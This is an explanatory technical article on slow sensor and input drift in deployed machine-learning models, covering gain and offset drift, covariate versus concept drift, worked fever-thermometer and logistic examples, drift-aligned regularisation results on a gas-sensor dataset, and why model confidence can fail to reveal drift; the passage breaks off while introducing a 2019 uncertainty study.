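# Slow sensor and input drift in deployed machine-learning systems

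## What is slow input drift, and how does a biased sensor differ from a changed world?

Slow input drift is a gradual change in the data that reach a deployed machine-learning model. The model takes in numbers, such as a temperature, the pixels of a scan or the voltage of a gas detector, and makes a prediction using a rule fitted to earlier examples. The rule works only as long as the numbers still mean what they meant in those examples. Sometimes the instrument ages and gives a different reading for the same quantity, which engineers call sensor drift. At other times the instrument works as well as ever, but the patients, the weather or the customers change. In both cases the readings shift a little each day, and no single reading looks wrong.

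A model should follow a fall in patients' temperature readings if the patients really have become cooler, but not if the thermometer has begun to read low. Telling the two cases apart generally takes evidence from outside the readings.

### The measurement equation

A reading and the quantity behind it are related, to a good approximation, by

x = a(t)z + b(t) + noise

where z is the true quantity, x is the reading and t is time. The term b(t) is the offset, a constant error that enters every reading whatever its size. The factor a(t) is the gain: the amount by which the reading rises when the true quantity rises by one unit. An ideal instrument that reports in the units of the quantity has a gain of 1 and an offset of 0. Sensor drift is a slow change in a, in b or in both.

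An offset of −2 lowers every reading by 2. A gain of 0.98 lowers a reading of 100 by 2 but leaves a reading of 0 unchanged, so it narrows the spread of the readings as well as moving their average. A check at the low end of the scale will therefore miss it.

Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not all those who drift are lost*, use this straight-line form for electrochemical sensors that measure oxygen dissolved in water. They kept four sensors in a tank at a constant temperature for about 17 days, and repeatedly bubbled compressed air through the water for three hours, then nitrogen for two. The true oxygen level therefore kept cycling between saturation and almost zero, but the peaks in the sensors' output shrank, which means their gain was falling. One sensor lost a great deal of its sensitivity while two others hardly changed, so a correction worked out for one sensor may not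 fit another, even if both are of the same type and sit in the same water.

The physical causes of drift are mostly mundane. Fouling is the build-up of slime or dirt on the sensing surface. In chemical poisoning, a substance binds to that surface and blocks the reaction the measurement depends on. Materials also age. *Advancing MEMS Gas Sensors Through Intelligent Sensing Architectures and Stability Enhancement Strategies*, a review of miniature gas sensors, lists crystal grains growing and layers peeling apart, and *Microwave Sensors for Dielectric Characterization* adds moisture uptake, oxidised copper and creeping adhesive. Some designers build in a second, reference channel and subtract it, but the microwave review warns that the two channels may age at different rates, which makes the difference drift as well.

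Particle detectors give an example of each term in the equation. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues, 2026) models a detector plane that has slipped out of place as a constant added to every recorded position, and radiation damage as a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the energy signal of each cell. In other sensors, one term may dominate. *Electrochemical nitrite sensing for urine nitrification* reports sensors whose offset stayed close to zero during use, while their sensitivity varied by 18 per cent in a large sensor and 61 per cent in a small one. The suspected causes are fouling and an ageing reference electrode.

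Replacing an instrument can affect a model in the same way as an instrument wearing out. When weather stations in the United States changed from glass thermometers to electronic ones, starting in 1984, recorded summer maxima fell by about 0.4 °C and minima rose by about 0.3 °C, according to *Contiguous US summer maximum temperature and heat stress trends*. *Gridded daily weather data for North America with comprehensive uncertainty quantification* describes new sensors at mountain stations that read higher than the old ones at low temperatures and lower at high temperatures, which is the pattern a change in gain produces. The electronic thermometers may well have been more accurate for maxima, but that doesn't help a model fitted to readings from the glass ones, because the model relies on the relation between reading and quantity staying the same as it was in training.

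The international vocabulary of measurement, kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), limits the term *instrumental drift* to changes in the instrument's own properties. It excludes changes in the quantity being measured and in any recognised outside influence. Hurst and colleagues make the same distinction by treating "environmental drift" separately, as when a humidity sensor's output changes because the air has warmed, even though the humidity has not changed. That error tends to go away when the air cools, but an error caused by ageing does not.

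### Covariate shift and concept drift

Machine-learning terms for changing data describe distributions, whereas metrologists' terms describe instruments. Let y be the outcome that a model predicts, P(x) the distribution of its inputs, and P(y|x) the probability of the outcome given the input. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y|x).

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates covariate shift with a car detector that was trained on sunny days and then used in snow. The images look different, but the same objects still count as cars. Its example of a changed relation is a patient who grows resistant to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect. Many authors, including Barboza and colleagues, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of x and y, and call the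 two cases "virtual" and "real" drift. The narrower sense, a change in P(y|x), is more useful here because that is where the whole difficulty lies. Barboza and colleagues' main complaint is that changes with different causes can look alike in the distributions but need different repairs.

Sensor drift and similar faults usually change P(y|x) as well as the inputs, though writers on safety often classify sensor drift as covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts system faults among the causes of covariate shift. Its examples include blurred camera images and a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that works in Fahrenheit.

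Suppose that the outcome depends on the true quantity and that this dependence, P(y|z), is stable. The model never receives z, only x. The probability that it needs is therefore an average over the true values that could lie behind the reading:

P(y|x) = ∫ P(y|z) P(z|x) dz

By Bayes' rule, P(z|x) is proportional to P(x|z)P(z), where P(x|z) describes which readings the sensor gives for a given true value. Drift in the gain or offset changes P(x|z), which changes P(z|x) and so, in general, P(y|x). A reading of 20 from the Celsius module means 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but the rest of the system treats it as 20 degrees Fahrenheit. In the measurement equation, this mix-up is a gain of 5/9 and an offset of about −17.8.

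So a drifting sensor normally produces concept drift in the model's data, even though the process that generates the outcomes has not changed. There are exceptions. If the outcome hardly varies with z over the range in question, an error in z does little harm. A damaged sensor may also give inputs that a sound one never gave, so no old reading has acquired a second meaning. For example, a blurred photograph of a frog is still a photograph of a frog. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "measurement shift" for this broad family of changes, in which the scene stays the same but the measuring system records it differently, as when a hospital moves to a different scanner. Calling this covariate shift does little harm for images, but it is misleading for a single numerical reading whose old and new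 ranges overlap almost entirely.

### A thermometer that reads low

In this illustrative example, a thermometer drifts until it reads 0.5 °C low. Fever means a true temperature of 38.0 °C or more, patients' true temperatures are normally distributed with a mean of 37.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. Before the drift, a patient with a reading of 37.6 °C has a 1.3 per cent chance of fever. After it, the same reading corresponds to 38.1 °C on the undrifted thermometer, and the chance of fever is 57 per cent.

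If the thermometer is accurate but the patients themselves become 0.5 °C cooler on average, the readings have the same distribution as with the faulty thermometer.

| Case | Mean true temperature | Mean reading | Patients with fever | Chance of fever at a reading of 37.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 37.2 | 37.2 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Thermometer reads 0.5 low | 37.2 | 36.7 | 13% | 57% |
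| Patients 0.5 cooler | 36.7 | 36.7 | 3% | 0.7% |

The readings alone cannot distinguish the second row from the third, but a model that still gives 1.3 per cent is badly wrong in the second row and nearly right in the third.

The chance in the third row has fallen slightly, from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent, even though the thermometer is working properly, because its readings are noisy. A reading of 37.6 could come from a patient at 37.4 or one at 37.8, and when warm patients become rarer, the cooler temperature becomes more likely. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be when the noise is large. In its example, the true values start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sensor adds noise with the same standard deviation, and the average reading then rises from 0 to 2. Before the change, the best estimate of the true value behind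 a reading x was x/2.

If the sensor is stable, the true values must have risen by 2, and the best estimate becomes x/2 + 1. If covariate shift holds, the best estimate remains x/2, which means the true values have risen by only 1 and the sensor has gained an offset of 1. If the true values have not changed, the sensor has gained an offset of 2, and the best estimate becomes x/2 − 1. All three cases produce identical readings. With a noisy sensor and no other inputs, pure covariate shift is therefore a rather special case, because the true values and the sensor offset have to change in the right proportion. The thermometer comes close to it only because its noise is small compared with the differences between patients.

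A drift of half a degree is realistic. *Accuracy and Precision of Third‐Generation Tympanic Thermometers With Varying Calibration Intervals* (Morri, Brugnolli and colleagues, 2026) compared ear thermometers with invasive probes in 550 patients at five hospitals in northern Italy. The ear thermometers read low, and the error was larger the longer ago they had been calibrated. The study's statistical model estimated the error at about 0.3 °C within three months of calibration, 0.5 °C between three and six months, and 0.7 °C after that. Three readings in a row by the same nurse still agreed almost perfectly, so repeated readings, which can reveal noise, did not reveal the offset.

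The study gives only limited evidence about drift over time, because the researchers compared different thermometers at different times relative to calibration and did not follow any one device as it aged. The results also varied widely between hospitals. Across the three groups, the estimated error rose from 0.27 to 1.02 °C at one hospital but only from 0.10 to 0.17 °C at another.

### How fast the change comes

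*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a drift by the points in the data where it starts and finishes, and calls the distance between them its width. An abrupt change, such as when someone drops the thermometer, has a width of zero. In a gradual change, in the strict sense, old and new conditions coexist for a while as the new ones become steadily more common. An incremental change is a continuous slide with no clear before and after. A recurring change brings back earlier conditions, as winter does.

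Ageing and fouling mostly cause incremental drift, although in everyday language it would be called gradual. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out that the intermediate stages of an incremental drift may not be statistically significant. If the thermometer's half-degree offset builds up over six months, for instance, it grows by less than 0.003 °C a day, about a seventieth of the standard deviation of the noise. Research has paid this pattern less attention than it deserves. For example, the 2026 benchmarking framework defines incremental drift and acknowledges its relevance, but concentrates on abrupt and gradual drift.

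Whether a change counts as abrupt or gradual also depends on whether the data come from one sensor or an average of many. Each American weather station switched to its new thermometer on a single day, which was an abrupt change. The stations switched at different times, and 60 per cent had done so by 1990, so the input to a model that used the national average would have changed gradually over years.

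### Two meanings of calibration

An instrument has good sensor calibration when its readings agree with a trusted standard. The JCGM defines calibration as an operation that first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to known values of the quantity, then uses that relation to turn an indication into a measurement result.

Probability calibration is agreement between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of a thousand patients a 10 per cent chance of fever, about a hundred of them should have one. A single paper can involve both this sense of "calibration" and the instrument sense without distinguishing them. Eastwood and colleagues write about changed measuring instruments, but when they warn that some methods of adapting a model "destroy model calibration", they mean that the model becomes extremely confident in every answer, correct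 or not.

When a sensor loses calibration after training, the model's probabilities usually become less well calibrated too, as the jump from 1.3 to 57 per cent shows. But a model can give well-calibrated probabilities using a thermometer that reads 0.5 °C low if it read equally low throughout training, because the training examples contain the same error. Repairing that thermometer would make the model's probabilities less reliable. A model can also be overconfident when its sensors are accurate.

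### What a model holds about the world

A model's "picture of the world" can refer to several things. One is its learned parameters, the numbers fixed in training that encode how outcomes relate to inputs. Many systems also keep a state estimate, a running best guess at quantities they cannot observe directly, such as a vehicle's position or the charge left in a battery. The phrase also covers the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs.

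A model's parameters tie it to particular instruments more closely than its accuracy suggests. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) compares two models that estimate the same temperature from different subsets of sensors. As the sensors' behaviour changes over time, the two models' estimates diverge markedly, even where their predictive performance looks adequate.

Systems differ in what incoming data can change. A frozen model, such as a fever classifier that is never updated, keeps the parameters it had at deployment and processes each input independently of earlier ones. Drift affects such a model only through the current input, and how much harm it does depends on the task. *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning* reports on a gas-sensor array after 60 days of ageing, when its baseline had risen and its response had weakened. The model's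 F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100 per cent, was still about 95 per cent for detecting that one of the target gases was present, but 54 per cent for identifying the gas and 31 per cent for judging its concentration.

A state-updating system also has fixed parameters, but it revises its state estimate with every reading. One example is a navigation system that combines satellite fixes with motion-sensor readings. An error in one reading can affect later estimates, because each estimate starts from the previous one.

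In a retrained system, engineers or an automatic process refit the model's parameters to recent data. If an independent probe supplies the true temperatures for that data, the model can learn that a reading of 37.6 now means 38.1. But if the temperatures treated as true come from the same low-reading thermometer, retraining builds the error into the parameters.

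## How does a drifting input change the predictions of a frozen model?

A frozen model applies the same function f to every input, so a drifting sensor can change its output only by changing the input. Suppose that sound sensors would deliver the readings x, and the drifting sensors deliver x + b(t). If b(t) is small, the output moves by approximately J(x)b(t):

f(x + b(t)) − f(x) ≈ J(x)b(t)

The Jacobian J(x) lists the model's sensitivity to each input, which is how much the output rises when that input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The formula multiplies each sensor's error by the model's sensitivity to that sensor and adds the products. It also covers gain errors, because a sensor whose gain is a(t) instead of 1 has an error of (a(t) − 1)z.

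The linear model f(x) = 2x₁ − 2x₂ has sensitivities (2, −2) everywhere. If both sensors drift up by 0.3, the output changes by 2 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. Engineers rely on this cancellation when they subtract a reference channel. But if the first sensor drifts up by 0.3 and the second drifts down by 0.3, the output changes by 1.2. Each sensor is off by 0.3 in both cases, so a monitor that records only how far the inputs have moved can't distinguish the harmless drift from the damaging one.

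With any number of inputs, the output moves by the length of J times the length of b times the cosine of the angle between them. A drift at right angles to J has no first-order effect, and a drift along J moves the output most for its size. With 128 inputs, a drift in a random direction typically moves the output about an eleventh as far as the worst drift of the same size. But real drift need not be random, since one contaminant can affect many sensors together, and the model may depend heavily on those sensors.

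In most models J also varies with x, so the same drift can change one prediction substantially and barely affect another. For example, a classifier was fitted before the thermometer in the previous section drifted. At a reading of 38.1 °C it gives a 57 per cent chance of fever, and near that reading its output changes by about 1.9 percentage points for every hundredth of a degree. If the thermometer reads 0.05 °C low, the predicted chance for a patient at 38.1 °C therefore falls by about 9.5 points. For a patient at 37.0 °C, the predicted chance is practically zero with or without the drift. The approximation becomes inaccurate for larger drifts. At 0.5 °C it gives a fall of 95 points, which is impossible from a start of 57, while the true fall is about 55 points.

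The formula is the same whether the thermometer or the patients have changed, so it predicts how much the output shifts but cannot show whether the shift is an error.

### Sensitivity multiplied by speed

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, extends this calculation to a whole deployment. The paper is a preprint by a single author. It follows the inputs X_t through time, with velocity Ẋ_t, meaning how fast they are moving and in which direction. The model's risk r(t) is its expected loss at time t. For classifiers the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. Over a deployment of length T, the theorem limits how much the risk can vary:

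Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖² dt

The proof starts from a classical inequality, which limits the variance of a quantity over a period of length T to at most T/π² times the integral of its squared rate of change. For a risk that climbs at a steady rate, this limit is only 22 per cent above the true variance. Landers then argues that the risk changes at most β times as fast as the model's score, the number the model converts into a probability. The score changes at the rate J(X_t)Ẋ_t. The risk can therefore vary widely only if the inputs are moving and the score is sensitive to movement in that direction.

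The theorem requires the inputs to move continuously and the loss to be smooth enough along their path. Its strongest assumption is that β links changes in risk to changes in score. For a two-class model evaluated against a fixed target probability, this link holds with β = 1. Landers points out that covariate shift alone does not guarantee the link.

It can fail because the expected loss at an input depends on how likely the outcome is there, as well as on the model's score. Imagine a completely flat model that gives every patient a 13 per cent chance of fever. If warmer patients start to arrive, fevers become more common and the loss rises, although the output has not moved at all. Landers adds a remainder term, q_t, for this effect:

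Var(r) ≤ (T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E(β‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖ + q_t)² dt

Making the model flatter reduces the first part of the sum but generally doesn't change q_t. In a simulated test, Landers moved an input from 0 to 2 and varied how strongly the outcome depended on it. When the outcome was equally likely at every input value, training the model to be flat along the drift cut the variance of the risk from 0.0092 to nearly zero. When the dependence was strongest, the variance was still 0.0055 with the flattened model. In all 400 flattened runs where the outcome depended on the input, the simpler bound failed and the bound with the remainder held.

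Landers's argument still works for drifting sensors if one follows the same cases through time, even though it excludes concept drift and a drifting sensor normally changes the relation between reading and outcome. A patient's fever does not change when the thermometer drifts, so the loss for that patient can change only through the model's score, and there is no remainder. In one of Landers's simulations, the labels stay fixed while an input drifts, and the simpler bound held there, although it was loose. The remainder becomes important when the population also changes.

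The bound also applies only to variation in the risk, not to its level. A model that is equally bad throughout its deployment has zero variance in risk.

### Training a model to be flat along the drift

If engineers know roughly which way the inputs will drift, they can train the model to be insensitive in that direction. Landers's method, drift-aligned tangent regularisation, minimises

average loss + λ E‖J(X)V‖²

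where the columns of V are the expected drift directions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the linear model with weights (2, −2), the penalty is zero if the sensors drift up together, since the model already ignores that movement. If they drift in opposite directions, ‖JV‖² is 8, and training will shrink the difference between the two weights.

Flattening the model along a direction removes its response to both drift and real changes in that direction. If the difference between the sensors also predicts the outcome, the model loses that information. The method can work well only when the drift and the useful signal point in different directions.

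The older alternative, isotropic smoothing, penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. Landers also tests hybrids that combine a strong penalty along V with a weak one in all other directions, in case the estimate of V is poor.

Landers compared the approaches in a simulation with two inputs. Both inputs helped predict the label during training, and then the second one drifted. Standard training gave an average risk variance of 0.0033 and a loss of 0.189 at the end of deployment. Isotropic smoothing gave 0.0004 and 0.172, and the aligned penalty gave 0.0002 and 0.136. A 20-degree error in the assumed drift direction raised the variance by a factor of 1.39 compared with correct alignment. When the penalty was at right angles to the true drift, the variance was about 30 times as high and the benefit largely disappeared.

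### Ten batches of gas measurements

In a simulation, the drift direction is known. To test on real sensors, Landers uses measurements introduced by Vergara, Vembu and colleagues in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012). They exposed an array of 16 metal-oxide gas sensors to six gases over three years and found that classifiers became worse at identifying the gas as the sensors drifted. In their experiments, a weighted combination of classifiers trained at different times coped well with the drift. The measurements are now a standard test, available from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data.

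*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes how the laboratory made the measurements. The array held 16 sensors, four of each of four commercial types. In each measurement, an automated system passed clean air over the sensors for 50 seconds, then a gas at a set concentration for 100 seconds, then clean air again for 200 seconds. The researchers reduced each sensor's response to eight numbers, two for its steady size and six for how it rose and fell, which gives the 128 features.

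The 13,910 measurements fall into ten very uneven batches over 36 months. Batch 4 has 161 measurements and batch 7 has 3,613. Ammonia accounts for 16 per cent of the first batch and 43 per cent of the second, while toluene almost disappears from batches 2 to 5. The last batch dates from month 36, six months after the previous measurements. The dataset is a series of snapshots, so it cannot show whether the inputs moved along the continuous path that Landers's theorem assumes.

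### Landers's results

Landers left out toluene and trained a small neural network to identify the other five gases from 1,610 measurements in batches 1 and 2. Landers used batches 3 to 5 to choose the settings and batches 6 to 10, with 8,523 measurements, to represent deployment. The network did not change after training.

Landers estimated the drift directions from batches 1 to 5 by removing the part of each feature attributable to the gas and its concentration, then taking the differences between the averages of successive batches. This gave four directions. The method used no deployment data, but it required exposures to known gases at known concentrations, which are available in a calibration laboratory but not at many field installations.

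The table gives averages over ten training runs. Volatility is the variance of the loss across the deployment batches, and macro accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five gases.

| Training | Cross-entropy | Volatility | Final-batch loss | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.151 | 0.646 | 3.010 | 0.576 |
| Aligned penalty only | 1.244 | 0.340 | 1.950 | 0.680 |
| Isotropic smoothing | 1.267 | 0.021 | 1.139 | 0.503 |
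| Hybrid chosen for low loss | 0.987 | 0.179 | 1.493 | 0.660 |
| Hybrid chosen for stability | 0.968 | 0.043 | 1.085 | 0.600 |

A model that ignores the sensors and gives each gas a 20 per cent chance would have a cross-entropy of about 1.61 and zero volatility. The standard network had a higher cross-entropy than this baseline even though it identified the right gas more than half the time, so many of its wrong predictions must have had high confidence. The aligned penalty brought the average cross-entropy well below the baseline and raised accuracy from 0.576 to 0.680, but cross-entropy in the final batch was still 1.950, above the baseline.

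Greater stability came with lower accuracy. Isotropic smoothing nearly eliminated the volatility but identified the correct gas less often than the standard network. The hybrid chosen for stability kept volatility low and had the lowest loss in the table, but its accuracy was 8 points below that of the aligned penalty alone. An alarm that acts on the most likely gas needs accuracy, whereas a system that uses the predicted probabilities may do better with the hybrid.

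Average accuracy also obscures poor performance on acetaldehyde. The hybrid chosen for low loss correctly identified only 7.3 per cent of the acetaldehyde samples, so its accuracy on the other four gases must have averaged about 81 per cent. The stability hybrid correctly identified 37.2 per cent of the acetaldehyde samples.

The clearest evidence that direction matters is a control in which Landers replaced the four estimated directions with four random ones, ten times. The results were almost the same as with standard training, with an average cross-entropy of 2.117 and an accuracy of 0.574. Every random set did worse than the estimated directions on all four measures in the table. A single estimated direction was not enough, with a loss of 2.158, but two lowered it to 1.452. Random directions are a weak comparison, however, because four out of 128 usually capture little of anything. A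 harder test would use the four directions in which the inputs vary most, which might overlap with the drift.

Another weakness of the comparison with standard training is that the aligned method used labelled measurements from batches 3 to 5 to estimate the drift, whereas the standard network used those batches only for choosing settings. An engineer with those labels could train the standard network on all five batches, but Landers does not report how well it would have done. The ten runs show that the result does not depend on the random start of training, but because they share the same sensors and the same history, they give little evidence of how well it would hold for another array.

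A setting's accuracy on early batches was a poor predictor of its accuracy on later ones. To qualify, the stability hybrid had to reach at least 90 per cent accuracy on batches 3 to 5, but it then averaged 60 per cent on batches 6 to 10.

Landers's two other field studies give weaker support. The first predicts carbon monoxide in an Italian city from a gas-sensor array and weather readings. With drift directions estimated before deployment, the aligned penalty lowered the average squared error only from 0.449 to 0.445 and reduced volatility in just four of ten runs. A variant that estimated the directions from deployment data, using all the inputs including the weather, mostly made the results worse. The second study predicts electricity demand in the Moroccan city of Tetouan from the weather and the calendar. The penalty cut the error by more than a third, but random directions did just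 as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to knowing the direction of the drift.

The same idea gives a warning score, which is the squared speed of the inputs times the squared sensitivity of the model in the direction they are moving. In the two regression studies, the score averaged over two or three periods had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the size of the next change in loss. For Tetouan, the speed of the inputs alone had a correlation of −0.34, but that study had only six monthly periods.

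### Ageing sensors and changing concentrations

The loss in the gas study could also rise for reasons other than ageing. Gas concentrations differ between batches, and a gas can be harder to identify at lower concentrations. Fonollosa and his co-authors report that some measurements, mainly in batch 7, have lower concentrations than planned because of an experimental error. Landers removes the effect of concentration when estimating the drift directions and gives each gas equal weight in the results, but acknowledges that the remaining imbalance may contribute to the changes in loss.

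*Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) uses a stricter definition of drift for this dataset, counting only changes in the sensors' response to the same gas at the same concentration. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) comes close to testing for drift in this sense. It takes up to 50 ethanol measurements from each batch, adjusts every feature for concentration and looks for changes over time. Six of seven statistical methods detected a change in the measurements, and the paper's main method placed a change at each of the nine boundaries between batches.

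So the response to ethanol very probably changed. It is less certain how much of the change came from ageing, because some batches cover concentration ranges that others do not, and the adjustment has to extrapolate where the ranges don't overlap. The change-point paper warns against reading its results as a measure of how the sensors aged.

### Other models on the same data

Several other groups have trained models on the early batches and tested them on later ones. They also found a large loss of accuracy, but their scores are not directly comparable with Landers's because the studies used different gases, batches and measures.

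In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) trained models on batches 1 to 5 and tested them on batches 6 to 10, with all six gases. None of the 17 existing models they tried had an F1 score above 0.60. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.56. The same type of model scored 0.98 under ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes all the batches before splitting them into training and test data. Mixing the batches hides the drift because the training data then include examples from every stage of it. The classifier combination from 2012 fell even further, from 0.98 to 0.29. Schaller and her colleagues' own system, which automatically selects and combines models, reached 0.76 without any data from the later batches, so a model can learn something about an array's later drift from its early history.

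Accuracy drops more steeply when a model is trained on less history. In *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained a very small neural network on the first batch alone. It was 92.6 per cent accurate on other measurements from that batch but averaged 38.7 per cent on batches 2 to 10. Its preprocessing already subtracted each sensor's median within every batch, which should remove a constant offset, so the remaining drop must have had a more complicated cause.

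A similar correction gave different results in an earlier study. In *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, Zheng and Paiva (2021) trained a logistic regression on the first batch and found that subtracting each batch's average kept accuracy at 70 to 75 per cent until batch 6. The model performed much worse after batch 7. Simple offsets may therefore account for much of the harm in the first year and a half, at least for that model. Logistic regression also beat the more flexible classifiers they tried, and they suggest that its simplicity and strong regularisation helped. That would fit the sensitivity argument, since regularisation keeps a model's weights small.

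In their data, real drift also went far beyond the range where J(x)b(t) is a good approximation. They scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 in the first batch, and the most extreme values in the second batch were −57.8 and 2,624. A model's slope between 0 and 1 is almost useless for predicting its output at 2,624.

*Anchor PCA* (Seiter, Fries and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence that the direction of drift matters. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses many features into the few directions along which the data vary most. Seiter and colleagues' version favours directions that are important in every early batch over those that vary strongly in only one or two. They used batches 1 to 6 to compress the 128 features to 20, trained linear classifiers on the compressed features and tested them on batches 7 to 10. Average accuracy was 68.6 per cent with ordinary PCA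 and about 75 per cent with their version.

This kind of compression is an extreme form of Landers's penalty, because a classifier that receives only 20 directions has no sensitivity to the other 108. The directions can be chosen without knowing the gas or its concentration. But classifiers that used all 128 features did about as well as those using the new method, so the method improves on ordinary compression but not on using all the features.

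None of these groups tested Landers's regularisation, and all of them used the same 16 sensors. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) say in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* that few drift datasets exist and that some are outdated or lack experimental detail. They have published a new dataset of 700 recordings from a commercial array of 62 sensors over 12 months. Other researchers could use it to check whether drift directions estimated early in an array's life still hold later.

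## Does the model's own confidence reveal the drift?

When a classifier outputs probabilities for two possible answers, its confidence is the larger of the two. For example, a patient with a 10 per cent predicted chance of fever gets the answer "no fever" with 90 per cent confidence. A small offset in a single sensor need not lower confidence, and can raise it while accuracy falls, so engineers cannot rely on confidence to reveal drift before they learn the true outcomes.

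### Measuring probability calibration

A reliability curve compares stated probabilities with what happened. To draw one, an analyst sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, then plots the observed frequency in each bin against the mean stated probability. A well-calibrated model gives points along the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

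ECE = Σ (nₛ/N) |observed frequencyₛ − mean stated probabilityₛ|

A simpler check subtracts the observed rate from the mean prediction over all cases. It can miss errors that cancel out, such as when a model predicts probabilities that are too high for warm patients and too low for cool ones.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. One that predicts the average fever rate for every patient has an ECE of zero but can't tell which patients have a fever. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a model separates cases with the outcome from cases without it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it.

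### A worked example

Suppose a quantity z has a standard normal distribution and the true risk of some outcome is σ(2z), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function. The model has learned this formula perfectly. The sensor that measures z then gains an offset of 0.5, so the model receives x = z + 0.5 and outputs σ(2z + 1).

At z = 0 the model gives a risk of 0.73, but the true risk is 0.50. The sensitivity formula from the previous section predicts a rise of 0.25, close to the actual 0.23. The offset adds 1 to the log-odds of every case, which multiplies the stated odds by about 2.7, so the whole reliability curve lies below the diagonal. When the model gives a 90 per cent risk, the outcome occurs 77 per cent of the time.

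The table gives the averages, computed by numerical integration. The last row shows the case where the sensor works correctly and the true values rise by 0.5.

| Case | Mean prediction | Observed rate | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Sensor reads 0.5 high | 64.8% | 50.0% | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| True values 0.5 higher | 64.8% | 64.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% |

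When the sensor drifts, accuracy falls by 4.5 points and average confidence rises by 1.8. The AUC stays at 0.86, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the cases in the same order. A team that tracked only the AUC would see no problem, even if it had the true outcomes.

As in the thermometer example, the two kinds of change give identical readings, so the model's confidence is the same for both. That confidence is accurate in the last row and 6.3 points too high in the row above.

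The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Binning by predicted risk gives an ECE of 14.8 points in the drifted case. Binning by confidence and comparing it with accuracy, as many studies of classifiers do, gives only 6.3 points. At z = 0 the model predicts "yes" with 73 per cent confidence and is right half the time. At z = −1 it predicts "no" with the same confidence and is right 88 per cent of the time. Both cases fall in the same confidence bin, so their calibration errors partly cancel.

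### Why confidence can rise

A logistic model is least confident at its decision boundary, where it gives both answers equal probability, and more confident further away. Drift that moves the readings away from the boundary therefore raises confidence whether or not the answers are right. With an offset of 3 in the worked example, the model would answer "yes" almost every time with an average confidence of about 99 per cent, but would be right about half the time.

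The direction of the drift also affects the model's confidence. Most patients in the thermometer example are well below the fever boundary. If the thermometer reads 0.5 °C low, their readings move further below it, and the mean predicted chance of fever falls to about 3.6 per cent, although 13 per cent of patients still have a fever. The model misses many fevers while becoming more confident overall. If the thermometer read high instead, more readings would be close to the boundary and confidence would fall.

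Many neural networks also become highly confident far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each one. An input scaled up far enough enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. The gaps between the class scores then keep growing, and the confidence approaches 100 per cent. This holds in almost every direction under a mild condition on the network's weights. The result does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values have a fixed range.

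The same paper shows that a radial basis function network, by contrast, gives all classes nearly equal probability once an input is far enough from the training examples, because it computes its scores from that distance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a later remedy for overconfidence by adding an extra class that receives the probability when an input is far from the data.

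These methods help only if the drifted inputs look unlike the training data. In the worked example, 0.27 per cent of readings lie more than three standard deviations from the training mean before the drift and 0.64 per cent after it. Nearly all the drifted readings fall where training examples were plentiful, so a distance-based method would not flag them.

Ensembles have the same limitation. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, and its confidence falls when those predictions differ. They tend to differ on inputs unlike those in training. At a reading of 0.5, the networks have all learned from the same examples, so they will all predict a risk of about 0.73.

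### Confidence under distorted inputs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared uncertainty methods under shifted inputs. As far as they knew, it was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind. They tested classifiers of images, text and advertising clicks. They distorted images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each.

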